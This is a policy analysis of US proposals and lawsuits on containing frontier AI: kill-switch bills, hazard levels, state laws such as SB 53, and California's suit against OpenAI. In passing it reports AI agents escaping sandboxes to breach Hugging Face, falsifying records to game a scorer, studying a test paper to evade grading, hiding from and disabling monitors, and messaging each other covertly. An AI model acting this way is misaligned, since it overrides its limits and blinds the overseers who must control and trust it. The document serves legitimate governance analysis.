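*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards for each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice.

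Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. The paper bases this arrangement on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The examiners would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

Developers already use scales of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers that include loss of control, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model needs extra protection. The main change would be that the government would write the levels and examiners would check the safeguards, so a company could no longer revise a level when it became inconvenient.

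The proposal covers containment less fully than it first appears to. Its scale includes loss of control, but the examiners' stated task is to see whether safeguards match a model's risk and protect it "from theft and misuse". Both involve a person doing something wrong with the model. Many existing safeguards also focus on what people might do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* reviews five, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and controlling who gets access. Neither of these two would have closed the connection in Anthropic's tests. The proposal also describes penalties mainly for military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear what would happen to a company whose civilian model had a faulty sandbox.

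Six months is also very little time to develop a scale for loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found the term in California's SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the EU's Code of Practice, but lawmakers would still have to decide how bad an event must be to count. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology about OpenAI's June proposals, noted that nobody yet has metrics for loss of control. Khan also expected that it would take years to build the evaluation methods and certified assessors those proposals rely on.

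Agencies could require every frontier model to run under the same basic safeguards for isolation, logging and halting while researchers work out the scale for ranking models. The proposal calls for testing the scale against real incidents, and the Hugging Face breach would be a good test. The scale would fail if it gave OpenAI's research model a low level because nobody planned to release it.

### The biosafety and nuclear precedents

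The scale copies two older American systems. The first is the set of four biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe in a laboratory manual.

| Biosafety level | Example of what a laboratory handles | Typical confinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary bench work and handwashing |
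| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; ventilated cabinets for work that could spray droplets |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Air that flows inward; two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

The manual is guidance, but separate federal regulations bind laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Anthropic borrowed the idea years ago for its AI safety levels, which it described as "modeled loosely" on the biological ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes this description.

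The Energy Department numbers its nuclear hazard categories in the opposite direction, with Category 1 the most dangerous. An accident at a Category 3 facility could have significant effects only close by, one at a Category 2 facility could affect more of the site, and one at a Category 1 facility could affect people beyond the site. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material the building holds and in what form. The operator must analyse what could go wrong and get the department's approval for its safety plan.

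Any hazard level in a containment standard would have to apply to the whole setup, including the model's tools, its safeguards and the number of copies. A pathogen's hazard class is fairly stable, so the tuberculosis bacterium needs roughly the same laboratory next month as it does today, unless somebody alters it. But a model can become much more dangerous without any change to its weights if the developer gives it new tools, removes a filter or lets many copies communicate. When OpenAI reran its July test with ChatGPT's usual safeguards in place, its models became much less likely to break into infrastructure. A single hazard level for the model would be wrong for at least one of those setups.

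The nuclear system handles change better because it classifies a facility and what is in it. Before an operator alters equipment or runs a new experiment, it must check whether the change falls outside the approved safety analysis and, if so, get the department's permission. An AI developer could follow the same procedure before connecting a model to a new tool or starting another round of training. But AI developers have no measurement for loss of control comparable to weighing plutonium. Training compute is easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can behave very differently.

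Microbiologists also usually know what they are handling before they choose a laboratory. A developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it, so the model must be confined before the developer knows which containment level it needs. One answer is to start each new model at the strictest level and relax the rules as evidence comes in. Unlike viruses, capable agents explore their environments, including the boundaries, as CoSAI notes, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

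High-containment laboratories also have leaks. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains shared by a research institute and a vaccine company, which had not agreed on who should pay for repairs. The laboratories had elaborate barriers, but neither organisation had taken charge of the drains. This is uncomfortably similar to what happened with the internal software service at OpenAI and the outside test environment at Anthropic, and it is the best reason to have examiners inspect the whole site as well as the model.

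### Fixed rules or performance goals

A regulator could write the standard as fixed technical rules, such as a ban on direct internet connections from a sandbox. It could instead set a performance goal, such as preventing agents from reaching any system outside their sandbox, and let the developer choose the method.

Companies know in advance what a fixed rule requires, and an inspector can check compliance before anything goes wrong. A small developer can follow the rule without hiring people to design its own system. But a company can obey the rule and still miss its purpose. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that its sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, even though its agents got out through an internal service.

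A performance goal covers that escape route and any other that nobody has thought of. It also lets a developer replace an old barrier with a better one without a change in the law. But it is hard to tell whether a company has met the goal before an agent escapes. A regulator could require the company to hire skilled attackers to try to break out of the sandbox, but a failed attempt may only mean that the attackers were less capable than the next model.

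The British committee wants more flexible regulation, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. The 2026 incidents support starting with fixed rules, because several failures involved precautions engineers already understood, such as closing a connection or switching on a monitor. The unknown flaw in July is the best argument for adding a performance goal, since no list of rules could have included it.

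Publishing the rules in detail is risky because models can read them. OpenAI's agents studied the research paper behind their hacking test to work out how the scorer might catch them, and a future model could study a standard that gave the exact settings of the monitors watching it. The regulator could publish the requirement to have monitors but show their settings only to examiners.

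## Powers to block or shut down a model

If an agent gets out of its sandbox, or a model looks too dangerous to use, someone has to be able to stop it. Congress has three options: it could let an agency order the developer to stop the model, let a court issue that order at an agency's request, or require developers to keep a working off switch and let them decide when to use it.

Under American workplace law, whether a regulator needs a judge's approval to stop dangerous work depends on the workplace. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out at once, and they must stay out while the operator challenges the order. In a factory, the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge for an order, and work can continue until the judge rules.

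Congress had not enacted any of these designs for AI by early December 2026. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict models under the AI Act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to have an off switch for their AI systems and let an agency order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach. It would apply to companies that offer outsiders an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year.

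These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend individual accounts that posed a risk. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The Department of Homeland Security would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have 90 days from enactment to write the rules and would update them every year.

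CISA could change which companies and models the law covers, after considering factors such as the cost to small businesses and how developers distribute model weights. The bill itself defines which incidents count, although Roll Call reported that CISA would decide this. CISA would have to consider a graduated response, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting it off.

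The bill does not expressly require companies to test their switches. CISA's standards for shutting down a model would be voluntary, and the bill provides for a compliance check only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. An untested switch might fail, for example if agents have gained administrator access to the developer's machines, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determining that one of four things had happened:

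- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a model
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

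The bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its examples are fairly serious, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but it sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deleted a folder against its user's instructions could arguably qualify. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

A company that broke the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

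The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the breach and the June export controls, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill would probably not have helped in June. Researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting a software flaw, and none of the four kinds of incident clearly covers that. The Secretary also can't act until an incident has occurred, so could not use the power to hold back a model that only looked dangerous.

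Several AI safety groups support the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) listed kill switches among the subjects of bills still stuck in committee.

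### The Senate's duty of care

A bill that could be used to stop a model before it does harm has been in the works among three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were close to proposing it over the summer, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

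By September, US Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

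Like a performance goal, a duty of care lets developers choose how to meet it. But developers need some idea of what counts as reasonable, and Rozen could not establish what the negotiators meant by "reasonable".

The senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. Cruz described the aim as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out most containment failures. The proposal would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. On 14 September President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules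 for AI.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

As of early December, the senators do not appear to have published a bill. Democrats have little reason to accept a weak compromise before they take control of Congress in January. But waiting will not get a bill past a presidential veto, since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

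### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, with blanks or brackets where the penalties should be. The bill would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53.

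The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No publicly disclosed AI incident has met these conditions, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese outlet Huxiu.

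Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to the court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

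Safety advocates disliked almost all of this. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock saw the same risk of a race to the bottom as in Illinois's audit law. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports but would never let the Commerce Department set its own standards. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a federal regime replacing state laws should at least be able to evolve.

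Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. This omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge would weigh the harms of an order only after finding that dozens of lives or $1 billion were at risk.

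Calvin's other, more serious objection is that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, and would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. If the Secretary of Commerce chose not to petition, nobody else could step in. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. Hashim did say that the draft had good provisions on company security and included ways to handle containment failures.

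Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposals included a government power to block deployments and would have kept state rules in place unless Congress passed equally rigorous ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the October draft reflected those recommendations. The draft includes a power to block models, but under conditions so strict that the government could rarely use it. After the June export controls, Anthropic had good reason to want limits on officials, and it also had a commercial interest in making its own products hard to stop.

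### What the government could have done in July

The agents were on Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until about 19 July. An order based on OpenAI's own report would therefore have come about a week too late to stop the break-in.

Even then, the kill switch bill might not have allowed an order, because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach occurred "during an internal evaluation". Homeland Security could have argued that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would probably have had the better argument.

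A sensible reason for this exclusion is that testers sometimes try to make a model resist shutdown, and developers would run fewer such tests if every success could lead to a government order. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the attack could not have influenced that wording. A narrower exclusion could cover only what happens inside the test environment.

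The bill might have worked better in May, when the agents were in training, because training is not obviously testing. Agents in training runs were leaving each other unauthorised messages by 12 May, and agents had reached the internet by 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, and Homeland Security could have ordered a pause a month before the breach. This assumes that the team understood what it was seeing and that the model had used enough computing power to be covered. If OpenAI had learned of the problem only from the alarm on 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

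The requirement to have an off switch would have added little, since OpenAI could already stop the runs at any time. A government order to stop the run would have made a difference only because OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm and let the run continue.

The power the senators discussed could not have blocked the research model's release, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Government auditors might have found the faulty sandbox if their powers covered internal systems, but nobody had published text that established whether they would.

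Anthropic's draft appears to cover internal use, and the breach was both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The Commerce Department would still have failed to show an imminent risk on the required scale. Its best argument would have been that many companies download models from Hugging Face, so tampering there could spread widely. But the agents had left by the time the department knew whose they were.

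| | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate talks, as of September | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal government | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | The government judges a model unsafe | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm |
| During a dispute | Order stays in force | Undecided | Model keeps running until the court rules |
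| Could it have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face? | Possibly, from about 10 June, if the May training incidents counted | Not by blocking a release; audits might have helped | Almost certainly not |

### Due process and political misuse

Under the kill switch bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This is more protection than Anthropic had in June, although the Secretary who issued the order would also be the first official to review it. The Secretary would have to give the reasons for the order to Congress, but not to the public.

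That is risky when loss of control is defined so loosely. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic did things in 2026 that nobody intended, so an official who wanted to punish either company could have looked for a pretext in those incidents. Anthropic has particular reason to worry. By June it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

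Officials can also misuse a power by leaving a favoured company alone. A court couldn't correct that under Anthropic's draft because it could act only on a petition. Requiring the Commerce Department to explain publicly why it had not acted on an evaluator's warning would help a little.

Congress could give an agency the power to stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Similarly, under workplace safety law, a judge who has not yet heard from an employer can restrain it for at most five days. With this power, the agency could act during an escape like the one in July, but could not keep a product off the market for weeks without a judge's approval.

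The trigger for an order could also depend on what the order would do. A threshold of 50 casualties is defensible for a step as drastic as suspending a product used by millions of people, but it is far too high for pausing one cybersecurity test, which might delay the developer's work by a few days. The same question applies to the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, because "serious and immediate danger" could describe very different situations.

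### Copies outside the developer's control

In July the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so switching off the models would have stopped every agent, including those sending commands to Hugging Face. It would not have cancelled the credentials the agents had collected or undone what they had already set up. A shutdown order should come with a duty to warn the owners of affected systems, so that they can change passwords and look for programs still running. The kill switch bill would require a company to notify the model's operators and users, but not these owners.

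If a model copied its weights to someone else's server, the developer's shutdown switch would not stop the copy. The bill partly addresses this by counting a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, so the Secretary could act before the weights were copied elsewhere. After that, the government would need help from the hardware's owner. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, so the copy might well run in a commercial data centre, where the operator could shut it down. But the bill gives Homeland Security no power to order this unless the operator is itself a covered company.

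A covered company that had published its model's weights might be unable to comply with the off-switch duty, because published weights cannot be recalled. CISA could exempt such models, leaving them without an off switch, or apply the duty strictly, which would in effect stop large companies from publishing weights. A developer that published weights without selling access would probably fall outside the bill.

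Lieu seems mainly concerned with closed-weight models, which developers keep on servers they control. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he based his case for urgency on hacks by these models. Anthropic's draft has the same limitation, because a court could suspend a developer's service for 45 days without affecting anyone who had already downloaded the model.

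## State laws and lawsuits

As of early December 2026, the only binding American rules written for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force during all of the year's containment failures. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws lets a state block a model or shut one down. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, describes the shutdown duty as one of that bill's most controversial provisions and notes that the newer bills in all three states left it out. Those newer bills rely mostly on disclosure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney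 general turned to much older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to publish their plans and report serious incidents to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state makes companies disclose what they know in the meantime.

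The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies even if the developer hasn't released the model, so it could cover OpenAI's research model if training used that many operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

These large developers must publish a safety plan that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect model weights and respond to incidents. The plan must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify each redaction and keep the original text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and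 Professions Code section 22757.12*.

A developer that breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation, as METR notes in its guide to these laws. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording covers only assessments that a company has made, so a company that has not yet assessed a research model has nothing to summarise, even if its staff use the model every day.

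The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) follow California's almost word for word, including the question of whether an incident involved internal use. The main change is a shorter reporting deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois went further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside evaluation too, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Developers in New York and California need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

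| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |

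A company that does business in all three states will probably write one plan, follow New York's deadline and hire an auditor to comply with Illinois's law. KPMG (2026) and the GW Regulatory Studies Center both suggest that the laws could become a national standard this way, unless Congress overrides them.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", according to the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. OpenAI could probably have argued that the breach of Hugging Face was not one of them.

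One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's own research machines. Even if those machines held model weights, the intrusion would not have been reportable on this ground, because it injured nobody.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct fits the definition well, since it includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the scale was too small, because the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. If each had cost $100,000 to clean up, the total would have been $4.1 million, about 0.4% of the damage threshold.

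The statute also lists loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. What happened in July seems to have been a loss of control, but agents could copy every private file that Hugging Face holds without causing death or injury.

The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

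When agents falsified records in July, they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A scorer grades answers but does not limit what an agent can reach, and there is only a weak argument that it is a form of monitoring.

The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but it was designed to test whether agents could break into particular target programs, not whether they would deceive the company running the test. The exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers any "structured testing", would have helped OpenAI far more.

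The remaining requirement, an increase in catastrophic risk, is the most open to dispute. California could have pointed out that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only pursuing a better score. The statute does not set a baseline for measuring the increase.

On this reading, OpenAI most likely had no duty to tell California about the year's largest containment failure, though it did tell the public.

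Some less dramatic incidents fit the deception category better. The agents that took over the German wiki shared tips on hiding from human monitors. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI also reported in the autumn that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Those agents were not in a test. OpenAI could still have argued that neither episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it would have made that judgment itself before any official saw the facts.

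The requirement of injury was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the amendments to SB 53, a change limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This keeps trivial reports away from a small state office, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the most useful reports in other industries. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who do usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

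A broader definition would probably not have given California more reports than it could handle. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if other developers had similar numbers, a few competent analysts could read several hundred reports a year. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would partly fix the problem because it counts loss of control without requiring an injury.

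SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, in a section that defines the same term slightly differently. The wording reproduced by FindLaw also counts theft of weights that causes property damage rather than injury. But the special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintained OpenAI's internal software service and noticed agents leaving each other notes might not have qualified.

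### SB 53's first year

Early experience with SB 53 suggests that plans companies write for themselves are hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's plan appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, Fortune reported. If ambiguity works as a defence, companies have a reason to write ambiguous plans. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

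Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how well the reporting works. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records system, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary, which will be anonymised, until January 2027. A company might reasonably want confidentiality while it is fixing a flaw, but there is less reason for it once the flaw is fixed.

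Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. They leave some fairly basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed those companies' plans should be. The writers know the system well, but some now work within it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI.

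### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a faulty environment without proper oversight. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

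The complaint's first page cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law. Under the first, the state can ask a court to stop conduct that harms a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. The second forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" includes breaches of other statutes, the state could in principle use this law to base a claim on a violation of SB 53.

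The nuisance claim is the more ambitious one. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that the breach is over and affected one company, and that a risk of future attacks is not yet a public nuisance. The 80 losses of control help Bonta because they suggest a continuing problem. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was, and some may have been as minor as an agent spending too long on a spreadsheet task it couldn't complete.

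Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The California precedent favours Bonta, although the hazard in that case was still present when the court ruled, because the lead paint remained in people's homes.

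The claim about misleading statements looks stronger. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. OpenAI's reports show that its chain-of-thought monitors were off during the cyber tests and that agents had already reached the internet in May. Bonta would still need to show that particular statements were likely to mislead people, and a general promise to take safety seriously is hard to prove false.

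Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list them.

The penalties depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a million times that Californians saw a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on a count of individual communications.

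An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money. A judge could require working monitors, isolated networks and outside inspections, much as a containment standard would, and could apply them to models that OpenAI never plans to release. The judge would first have to decide what good containment looks like, based on conflicting testimony from each side's experts. The litigation could also take a long time, as the lead paint case did, which began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. California could ask for a preliminary injunction, or OpenAI could settle early, but a final judgment may not come while the present generation of models is still in use.

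OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. His point about other labs is factually fair, since Anthropic had containment failures too, but it is weaker as a legal defence. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

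The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's openness. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri called the company's response to the breach "extensive and transparent". Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI has published a great deal about Hugging Face, while Bonta mainly wants to know about the other incidents.

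### Other suits and investigations

A few days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a broader case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants as well as OpenAI. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". They also describe incidents outside the test lab, including a false report by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by an OpenAI model to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

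Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if the conduct caused them to lose money or property. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. The remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a judge would have to decide what five companies may build.

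Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. If OpenAI's account is right, that is wrong, and the mistake would matter because many legal duties begin at release. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but those cases concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children.

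The Federal Trade Commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began over the summer, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

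The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Its data security orders often last 20 years and require outside assessments every two years. A similar order on containment would give the FTC much of what the audit bills in Congress propose, though only for companies it had investigated.

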